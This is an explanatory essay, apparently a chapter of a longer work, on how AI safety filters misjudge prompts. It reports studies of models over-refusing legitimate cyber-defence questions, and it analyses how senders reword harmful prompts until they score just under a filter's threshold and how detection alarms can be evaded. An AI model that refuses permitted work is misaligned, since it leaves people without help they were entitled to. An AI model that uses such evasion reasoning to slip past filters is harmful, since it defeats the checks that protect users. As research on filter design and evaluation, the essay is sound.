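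Tests on ordinary questions can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences for a type of language model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. With two of these defences, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but its refusal rate on XSTest, which was 12% without any defence, rose by 8 percentage points with one and 16 with the other.

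High XSTest scores are weaker evidence than they used to be, because developers can train on similar material. HaloGuard's developers, for example, list about 21,000 records under XSTest's name among their sources for generating training data.

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), word substitutions reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 20 percentage points across five Qwen3.5 models. But the share of replies that a guard model rated as harmful rose by at most 2.6 points.

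Harmless-sounding words can affect a verdict. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku label news comments for toxicity. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled a friendly recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when it addressed "you", but not when it referred to "they". The bias did not appear in the chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance tested, so it may not affect prompt filters. Still, the result shows that a labeller can have an unexpected bias and pass it on to any filter trained on its labels.

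### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

People who defend computer networks routinely use attackers' vocabulary because they have to analyse malware and study how intruders got in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a US student competition. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study measures refusals by three language models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) and doesn't test a separate filter. Newer models may behave differently.

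The models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing one of 11 attack-like terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. They refused 44% of requests about making systems more secure and 34% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Security specialists complained of similar refusals by Fable 5's filters at its launch.

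Vocabulary mattered less than the ratio of 2.72 suggests. The published percentages are consistent with 118 requests containing attack-like terms, of which the models refused 36. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were for requests that contained none of the 11 terms.

This helps explain another result from Campbell and colleagues, who tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A predictor that used only attack-like terms and claims of authorization ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, did so 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a request's meaning resembles that of an attack, which depends only partly on particular words.

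The paper also calls the requests without attack-like terms "semantically equivalent" to those with such terms, but they were different requests from the same competition. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the tasks rather than the wording.

Students who said they were on the defending team didn't get more help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. After a language model removed these mentions, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of this fall may be ordinary variation between runs, because the paper's appendix describes rewriting prompts that a model had already refused. The models refused 50% of requests that had both attack-like terms and a claim of authorization, but this figure appears to rest on only ten requests.

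The 12.2% refusal rate is probably too high as well. The team detected refusals by searching responses for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, this method counted 50% as refusals, while people counted 35%. If it overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the true rate would be about 8.5%.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that companies should treat authorization as a signal from the system instead of text in the prompt. This is sensible because an account the company has checked is much harder to fake than a typed claim such as "I'm on the blue team".

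### Matched pairs

When a prompt reveals the user's intent, developers can train a filter to rely less on alarming words by giving it pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but have opposite labels.

The technique comes from general work on language classifiers. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton published a method for revising texts just enough to reverse their labels, for example by turning a positive review into a negative one. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. The same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues used such small edits to build contrast sets, which test where a classifier's boundary lies around a particular example.

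A simple classifier shows why the pairs help. Suppose the filter adds up a weight for each word to get its logit. In training, each example changes the weights of its words in proportion to the label minus the score, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the word "accelerant" appears once in each half of a pair, the combined change to its weight is proportional to

(1 − score of the harmful prompt) + (0 − score of the harmless prompt)

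If both prompts score 0.9, this comes to 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, so the weight falls. Once the two scores add up to 1, the pair no longer changes the weight of "accelerant". To push the scores further apart, the filter has to use the words that differ. Modern filters are far more complicated, but the pairs also push them to rely on the words that differ.

HaloGuard's developers built many pairs like this. They wrote a set of policies with 2,940 narrow subcategories, most of them under 29 harmful topics. Each harmful subcategory lists words it shares with legitimate requests and the harmless uses a filter is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and the harmless uses include fire-investigation reports and fire science courses.

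A language model then wrote each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart, both in the style of a real user's message. The harmless version had to have a legitimate purpose, such as history, journalism, law or medicine, and could not ask for instructions. The developers applied the same disguises, such as role play or unusual formatting, to both prompts so that the filter couldn't treat a disguise as proof of harm. They also kept each pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so that the filter wouldn't be tested on a prompt after training on its counterpart.

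The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests. The everyday requests are included because a filter trained on too few of them may flag a prompt just for being unusual.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven tests of prompts, compared with 87.0% for the best competing guard, which has 7 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of about 92%, but the report gives its false positive rate as 3.5% in one table and 4.7% in another, and its false negative rate as 9.6% and 7.7%, respectively.

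These are strong results for such small models, but they don't show how much the matched pairs contributed, because the report doesn't compare HaloGuard with a version trained without them. The developers also used the training portions of four of the seven test datasets as style references, which may have given their filter an advantage. Even with matched pairs, the smaller model wrongly flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages on the team's own multilingual test. The table for that test gives a false positive rate of 22% in English, but the accompanying text gives 4.3%.

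Matched pairs also conflict with training that makes a filter consistent across paraphrases, because they demand very different scores for very similar texts.

### When developers judge their own misses

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of the filter's apparent mistakes on English tests. They concluded that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of cases, the filter was wrong in 45.6%, and 2.9% were too ambiguous to decide. They judged the label wrong for 77% of the missed harmful prompts but only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%.

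The developers' examples are persuasive because few people would want a filter to block them. One is "Write a plan for world domination", which a test counted as harmful, and another is a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The developers also deserve credit for publishing the original scores and accepting nearly all the false alarms as real mistakes.

HaloGuard's developers judged the labels by the same policies they had used to generate the training data, which gave the filter an advantage when it disagreed with a label. Ferrao's students, who couldn't see the original labels, changed slightly more prompts from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe. Their prompts were different, so this doesn't refute HaloGuard's result, but it suggests that labelling errors don't always favour a filter.

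A bigger problem is that the developers reviewed only the prompts where the filter disagreed with the test's labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless. The filter misses 95 of the harmful ones and flags 43 of the harmless ones. If reviewers decide that 73 of the misses were really harmless, the false negative rate falls from 9.5% to 2.4%. But some of the other 905 prompts labelled harmful may also be mislabelled, and the developers wouldn't find these errors because the filter agreed with the labels. If 45 of the 905 are really harmless, correcting their labels would raise the filter's false positives from 43 to 88.

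HaloGuard's developers call their corrected figures conservative because they still counted ambiguous and unreviewed failures as mistakes. That is true of the failures, but the figures leave out any cases where the filter and the test made the same error.

Medical researchers also face this problem. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, retesting the disputed samples raised a test's measured sensitivity for an infection other than *M. pneumoniae* from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. Other teams don't make such corrections. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new product in 55 of 86 disputes, but the researchers left every result unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes the disputed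 results without using them to recalculate performance.

Filter developers could keep the original score as the main result and use their reviews to find bad training data. If they want to correct the score, they should also review a random sample of the cases where the filter and the label agree. Reviewers should not see the label or the filter's decision. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used blinded reviewers to check an automated judge of model responses. They reviewed only disputed cases, without seeing the original label or the judge's verdict, and overturned 16 of 74 apparent misses (22%). The material was different from HaloGuard's, so the gap between 22% and HaloGuard's 77% can't be attributed to blinding alone.

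### A third label

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", which avoids forcing a contested prompt into a category that many people would reject. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which deals with models that also take images, has a similar middle label for text that shows an intention to help with harm but gives no concrete steps, and for harmless advice that someone could misuse.

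Adding a third label can increase disagreement, because labellers have to agree on two dividing lines instead of one. In *SalamahBench*, moving from two labels to three reduced agreement on 1,440 responses from 85.8% to 78.1%, and kappa from 0.71 to 0.60.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) has annotators choose one of four actions: allow, warn, review or refuse. Two annotators chose the same action in 85.5% of 27,819 cases involving text and images. When both chose either warn or review, they chose the same one 91% of the time. In most disagreements, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse the request.

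The operator must still decide how to handle a controversial prompt. A homework app for children might block it, while a newspaper might allow it for its reporters. If an operator always blocks or always allows controversial prompts, the system again has only two outcomes. The extra label is still useful because each operator can choose how strict to be without retraining the filter.

The operator also has to know what the filter's score measures. Suppose engineers train a filter on labels from many people, and it gives the earlier question about a fatal dose of painkillers a score of 0.4. If the filter is well calibrated, about 40% of labellers would call the question harmful. The rule for setting the threshold instead uses the probability that answering will lead to harm, which might be one in a thousand. An operator who applied a threshold of 0.01 to the filter's score would block every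 question that more than 1% of labellers would call harmful.

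## Why a small change can carry a prompt across the boundary

A filter sometimes changes its verdict after an edit that would seem trivial to any reader. Natural paraphrases can cause this by accident, but a person can also search for an edit that does it. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has deliberately changed it to make a classifier get it wrong. Most of what they know about the causes comes from image classifiers, which can switch from one confident answer to another after a change too faint to see. The geometry is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, such as the linear probes that some filters use.

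### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear probe computes the logit w·x + b from the activations x, the weights w and a constant b. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the set of points where this logit is zero. The boundary is a straight line with two activations, a flat plane with three, and still flat with thousands.

The shortest route from a point to the boundary runs parallel to w. Moving a distance t along it changes the logit by t × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

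distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose there are two inputs with values 3 and 2, the weights are 3 and 4, and b is −5. The logit is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, ‖w‖ is 5, and the distance is 2.4. (For any other threshold, subtract that threshold's logit before taking the absolute value.)

An input can have a high score and still be close to the boundary. Multiplying both weights and the constant by ten would raise the logit to 120, but the distance would still be 2.4, because it depends on the size of the logit relative to the weights. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can reverse the verdict of a classifier with no constant if |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

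### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and a typical input value is about 1 in size. Someone adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every other input. Each change adds 0.01 to the logit, so together they add 100. If the direction of each change were chosen by coin toss instead, most of the changes would cancel out, and the logit would typically move by only √10,000 × 0.01, or 1.

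By the same square-root rule, if the input values have random signs, ordinary logits fall mostly within 100 or 200 of zero. A 1% change to every input value can therefore carry many ordinary prompts across the boundary, but only if each change goes in the right direction. The worst-case change also moves the logit further relative to a random change as the number of input values grows, from 10 times as far with 100 values to 100 times as far with 10,000.

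Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong. When they shifted every pixel up or down by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever made an error more likely, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read digits after a change of that size.

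A neural network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86–90% of adversarial images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the figure to 18%. The difference fits the arithmetic, because random noise in so many dimensions almost never points in the direction that most increases the network's error.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

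An accuracy test counts only the inputs that a classifier already gets wrong. To include those that a small change could turn into mistakes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the total in two:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong either as they are or after some change no larger than a chosen size ε. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w and a threshold of 0.5, these are the correctly classified inputs with logits between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives a similar band of scores for a theoretical model with high-dimensional inputs.

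Suppose a filter judges 10,000 prompts. It gets 300 wrong and another 1,200 right, but those 1,200 are close enough to the boundary that a small change could carry them across. The ordinary error is 3% and the boundary error is 12%, which add up to a robust error of 15%. An accuracy test would give 97%, because it counts the 1,200 prompts near the boundary as correct.

Reducing a classifier's robust error can increase its ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues imagine a line divided into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A perfect classifier has an ordinary error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an error of 50% on both measures, so its robust error is lower even though it is useless.

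The comparison unfairly penalizes the perfect classifier, because a point's correct label changes when it moves into the next strip. A small enough ε usually avoids this problem for images, but it is much harder to avoid for prompts because a single word can change the correct verdict.

### Why mistakes lie so close to ordinary inputs

The arithmetic accounts for how small changes add up, but not for why training leaves the boundary so close to so many inputs. Goodfellow's team attributed this to the parts engineers use to build neural networks, which behave almost linearly because that makes the networks easier to train. Although the networks are not linear overall, the team supported this explanation by calculating the worst change to each image as if the network were linear around it. This crude method made one network misclassify 89% of the images.

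Later work found problems with the strict version of this idea. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network's output bends between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the output bent more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that linear classifiers aren't always vulnerable to such examples. But a boundary with many slight bends can still be nearly flat, so the linear formula may predict distances well even if the strict theory is false.

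Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested such predictions. They added random noise to an image many times and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the network got wrong. If the boundary is flat, then

distance to the nearest mistake = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the flip-rate formula. With a σ of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, each image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. The nearest mistake is more than 20 times closer, even with an ordinary boundary.

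The mistakes that Ford's team found in several image networks were at roughly the predicted distances. In one example the predicted distance was 0.081 and the mistake they found was at 0.159; in another, the figures were 0.246 and 0.189. This suggests that an adversarial example is often just the nearest part of a region that random noise also hits occasionally. It doesn't explain why the networks make mistakes on noisy images.

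A classifier can make mistakes close to typical inputs even when mistakes are extremely rare. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere around it. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

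The team proved that any classifier for this task faces a limit. The average distance to the nearest mistake can't be much more than

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √(number of dimensions)

In 500 dimensions, this gives a distance of about 0.10 for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time and 0.23 for one that is wrong once in 10 million times. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

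Real images don't fill a sphere evenly, and for them the limit is much looser. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. The mistakes of a real network with an error rate of 0.7% lay at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone would have allowed mistakes much further away, so something about what the network learned must have brought them closer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

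Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. To test this, they would, for example, alter a picture of a dog almost invisibly until a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

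In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. Learning from the visible content would now lead the network to wrong answers, but it still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

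I find no single experiment here conclusive, but the mislabelled images are the best evidence about causes because the team changed what the networks could learn and saw the predicted result.

These patterns don't account for every case, though. Ilyas's team acknowledges that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of model weights.

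A newer proposal starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The overlaps usually cause little interference, but someone can choose an input that activates many overlapping features at once, and the small effects then add up as in the example with 10,000 inputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that toy networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that training the networks on such examples reduced superposition. In a real image network they could test only the second effect, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They also note that researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples.

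Several of these accounts could be true together. For instance, overlapping features could explain how a network comes to depend on patterns that people ignore, and Ford's formula would still predict the distance to the nearest mistake.

### What carries over to text

Someone can change an image slightly by adding 0.01 to a pixel, but can't adjust a word that way. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) points out that language is discrete, depends on meaning and is sensitive to how software splits it into tokens. A fair test therefore has to check that an edited text is still fluent and means the same thing.

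Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether an edit is small. They can count the changed characters or words, but a one-word edit may reverse the meaning. They can also compare embeddings, but these may be similar for two different names. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), three automated methods reduced a news-topic classifier's accuracy from 92% to between 57% and 82%. All three tended to replace proper nouns and abbreviations, so some of the edits may have changed the text's meaning.

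The model converts text into numbers called activations, and the distance formula applies exactly to the activations that a linear probe reads. It gives the shortest distance they would have to move to reach the boundary. There may be no text that produces the activations at the nearest point on the boundary, so a change to the text may have to move them farther.

A small edit to the text can also move the activations a long way. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured this with ordinary typos in three language models. Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard kept the activations at that token about the same length but turned them by an average of 43 to 56 degrees. Turning activations of length R by an angle θ moves them 2R × sin(θ/2), which is 0.85R for 50 degrees. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

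The team then tested a probe that detects malicious messages from the activations at the last token. They added common typing errors to each message, changing 3.3 characters on average, mostly near the end. With false positives limited to 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of the malicious messages, down from 97.4% without the errors.

The AUC, a common summary of a classifier's quality, is the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one. It fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed a more than fivefold increase in undetected malicious messages. Adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance.

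The drop in detection depended heavily on which tokens the probe read. The table shows how far the share of malicious messages caught fell, in percentage points, with false positives again limited to 1%.

| What the probe reads | Errors mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, with a small network's outputs averaged | 0.3 | 16.8 |
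| Whole message, giving most weight to selected tokens | 0.5 or less | About 3.8 |

Reading more tokens dilutes the effect of a few errors near the end of a message, but it helps much less when the errors run throughout. For the last-token probe, David and colleagues found that a better remedy was to add a short fixed text after the message and read the activations there. They did this in a temporary copy of the model's state, so it didn't affect the user's answer. The effect of the typos had mostly faded by that point, and the loss was only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when the probe was trained on messages with typos.

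These were stress tests, and the mix of errors may not match what real users type. Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typos. When the team tested probes on a dataset left out of training, the average AUC fell to between 81% and 92%, even with no added errors.

Nobody chose these typos to fool the probe, so they are closer to Ford's random noise than to Goodfellow's worst case. If probes follow a similar rule to image networks, a carefully chosen edit could have the same effect while moving the activations less, though the typo experiments don't test this.

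Text classifiers also learn shortcuts that resemble the patterns in Ilyas's experiment. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts rely on trigger words and the way instructions are phrased, and perform poorly once a test controls for these cues. People can see these cues, unlike the faint patterns in images. But like those patterns, the cues can predict the label in the training data, even though they aren't what makes a request harmful.

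### When a small change should alter the verdict

A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the right answer doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that training a classifier to be less sensitive can make it too invariant. A filter trained to ignore all small changes may therefore miss some that should change its answer.

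The team altered images of handwritten digits, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and asked 40 people to label the results. They then tested a classifier that was certified to stay correct on 87% of the standard test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

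The proof was valid, but it assumed that no change within the limit would alter the right answer. Other robust classifiers had the same problem. When changing a few pixels led people to choose a different digit, an ordinary network's answer matched theirs 80% of the time, while the five robust networks' answers matched 27–58% of the time. A standard accuracy test doesn't reveal this fault because it contains few such images.

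Two ways of changing the earlier question "How do I break into my neighbour's car?" make the conflict easy to see.

| Prompt | Change from the original | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I break into my own car?" | One word | Allow |
| "What's the easiest way to get inside the car next door without its key?" | Nearly every word | Block |

If no one-word change can alter a filter's verdict, the filter must give every prompt the same verdict, including the owner's and the thief's, because a series of one-word edits can turn any text into any other.

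Limiting the effect of each word is less drastic but has the same conflict. The filter in the earlier example gave the neighbour's car a score of 0.95 and the user's own car 0.06, a gap of 5.7 in the logit. If one word could move the logit by at most 1, the filter could still separate the two questions, with scores such as 0.62 and 0.38, but both would be close to the threshold. Raising the limit to 5.7 would allow the original scores, but a paraphrase that changed ten words could then move the logit by as much as 57.

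On a test made up only of such pairs, a perfect filter would have an ordinary error of 0% and a robust error of 100% for one-word changes, like the perfect classifier on the striped line. The problem would be measuring distance by the number of changed words, which puts the harmless question closer to the original than the harmful paraphrase is. A better measure would treat a change as small only if the correct verdict stayed the same. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a measure that always ranks changes correctly is as hard as building a classifier that is always right.

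Developers can still approximate such a measure by using paraphrases to show a filter which differences to ignore and matched pairs to show it which to detect. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested a similar combination on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers first trained a model called BERT to ignore synonym swaps. This lowered the success rate of attacks that used synonyms from 36% to 11%, but raised the success rate of attacks that replaced a word with its opposite from 56% to 63%.

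They then trained BERT to represent synonym versions of a sentence as similar to the original and antonym versions as different. This lowered the success rate from 37% under ordinary training to 26% for synonyms, and from 57% to 34% for antonyms, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Developers can therefore reduce both faults at once, although training on synonyms alone protected the model better against synonym swaps.

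## Why adversarial prompts collect near the threshold

A classifier's boundary can lie close to most of its inputs even if nobody tries to cross it. Prompt filters have the further problem that users who want a harmful answer can reword a prompt until the filter lets it through, and then have no reason to reword it again. Such prompts should therefore collect just below the threshold. The theory behind this prediction is well developed, but direct measurements are scarce.

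### The cheapest way to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change an input before Jury judges it, and both players know how much effort each change takes. Contestant wants to be accepted with as little effort as possible. Jury wants each verdict to be correct for the original input.

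Their opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which is a good predictor of success. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. Their other main example is spam. A spammer can get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but this makes the message much less useful to the spammer.

Contestant's best strategy is to leave the input alone if it already passes. If it doesn't, Contestant switches to the passing version that takes the least effort to reach, provided passing is worth more than that effort.

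Suppose a prompt filter has a threshold of 0.5, an answer is worth 1 to the sender, and lowering the score costs 5 per unit. For a prompt that scores s, where s is at least 0.5,

cost of passing = 5 × (s − 0.5)

This is less than 1 if s is below 0.7. Senders who start between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore reword their prompts until s is just under 0.5, and those who start higher give up. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) notes that going further past the threshold would take more effort without any benefit.

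If 1,000 harmful prompts had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 10 would score between 0.49 and 0.50. After the rewording, about 210 would score in that range.

An operator who expects senders to revise their prompts to get under the threshold can lower the threshold in advance. The largest score reduction worth making is 1/5, or 0.2, so the operator moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. A sender whose prompt starts at 0.5 or above would then have to reduce its score by more than 0.2 to pass, which is not worth doing.

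| Original score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Passes unchanged | Passes only if the sender rewords it |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Passes after rewording | Blocked |
| 0.7 or above | Blocked | Blocked |

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of this result for linear classifiers. If the threshold moves by exactly the amount that people can profitably change their scores, everyone gets the verdict that the old threshold would have given their original input. Prompts still pile up, but now they do so just under 0.3, and the pile consists of prompts that started between 0.3 and 0.5.

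### Who pays for a stricter threshold

The lower threshold gives the intended verdicts only if honest users also reword their prompts when they need to get past the filter. Someone whose harmless question scores 0.4 could get it through by spending 0.5 units of effort on rewording it. But most people don't know their question's score and won't expect to have to disguise the question, so the filter will block them.

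Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, any stricter threshold that makes the institution's decisions more accurate when people game them also increases this burden. They argue that institutions should consider thresholds between the two extremes. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 would stop harmful senders who start at 0.6 or above and, among honest prompts, affect only those between 0.4 and 0.5. Anthropic made the same kind of tradeoff when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5.

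Milli's team showed that the burden can also be heavier for groups already at a disadvantage, and illustrated this with US credit scores. A prompt filter could place a heavier burden on people who write in languages where it overestimates harm, as the smaller HaloGuard model did in Indic languages.

The game only roughly models how people reword prompts. The example assumes that the effort of rewording depends only on the change in score. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal classifier when effort has a similarly simple form, but proved that when it can take any form, finding even a good approximation can be computationally intractable. Rewording can also change what a request is for. If a sender has to remove the dangerous part to get a low score, letting the new version through isn't a mistake, but it would count as one in the game, where the correct decision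 depends on the original prompt.

The standard model also assumes that people know the classifier perfectly and always choose the best response to it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises this assumption and points to evidence that people sometimes spend effort changing their inputs in the wrong direction. Such mistakes would make inputs less concentrated near the threshold.

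The cost of lowering a score can also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose early decisions affect how much it costs people to game later ones. Suppose a strict filter led people to share rewordings that work, and the cost fell from 5 per unit to 2.5. Senders could then profitably lower their scores by up to 0.4, and the operator would need a threshold of 0.1 to keep out everyone who started at 0.5 or above.

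### Stopping at the first success

A sender's prompts can end up near the threshold even if the sender knows nothing about the filter's scores. Suppose someone keeps rewording a harmful request, and the logits of the different wordings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 (a score of 0.88) and a standard deviation of 0.9. About 1.3% of the wordings will score below 0.5, so if the attempts are independent, the sender will need 76 on average to get a score below 0.5.

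The wording that finally passes usually does so narrowly. Its logit averages −0.31, equivalent to a score of 0.42, and its score is between 0.38 and 0.50 about four times in five. Wordings that barely pass are much more common than wordings with very low scores, so the sender usually finds one of them first, without aiming for the threshold.

Attackers reword a blocked prompt until it passes, which often leaves its score just under the threshold. Honest users do the same when a filter wrongly blocks their question. A score in that range may therefore be a sign that someone has been rewording a prompt, but the score alone isn't enough to tell why. Because adversarial prompts collect there, a filter calibrated on ordinary traffic can understate the risk at those scores.

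### Prompts that score as confidently safe

An operator could set an alarm for prompts that only just pass, such as those with scores between 0.1 and 0.5. In the example above, this alarm would catch almost every successful rewording.

The alarm is much less effective if the filter is overconfident. Suppose the logits in the example were nine times as large, which would make the filter about as overconfident as Llama 3.1 8B was in Hu's tests. The same wordings would pass, but about half of them would now score below 0.1 and not trigger the alarm. The operator could fix this particular problem by rescaling the scores.

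Rescaling can't help when the filter gives a harmful prompt one of its lowest scores, and some filters have large blind spots of this kind. Lek and colleagues found that moving a single phrase can make a filter's score jump from one extreme to the other, so a small edit may take a prompt past the alarm without triggering it. People can also adapt to the alarm. If prompts that trigger it are blocked, the threshold is in practice 0.1, and prompts will start to collect just below 0.1 instead.

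Another kind of alarm checks whether a small change to the input would alter the verdict, without using the score. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such an alarm can work only as well as the classifier behind it. The paper is about image classifiers, but the proof is easy to follow with words in place of images.

Suppose the alarm rejects any prompt whose verdict would change after two or fewer word changes, and someone gets a harmful prompt past both the filter and the alarm by changing four words. Every text within two word changes of the new version must then also pass the filter, including the halfway version with only two of the four words changed. The filter therefore already fails against a two-word change to the original. To catch every four-word attack, the alarm needs a filter that reliably withstands two-word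 attacks.

The alarm also rejects inputs near the boundary that nobody has tampered with. In the previous section's example of boundary error, it would reject all 1,200 prompts that the filter judged correctly but that lay close to the boundary. It is also slow, because it has to search through every nearby text.

Tramèr proved that any detector that works against changes of a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, though running that classifier would take an impractical amount of computation. Researchers can use this result to check claims about detectors. For example, if a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images safely under changes of 8/255 per colour value, then a classifier exists that is right on 90% under changes of 4/255. The best classifiers at the time managed about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of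 them implied classifiers far better than any that had been built. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors completely.

### Why a filter does worst at its threshold

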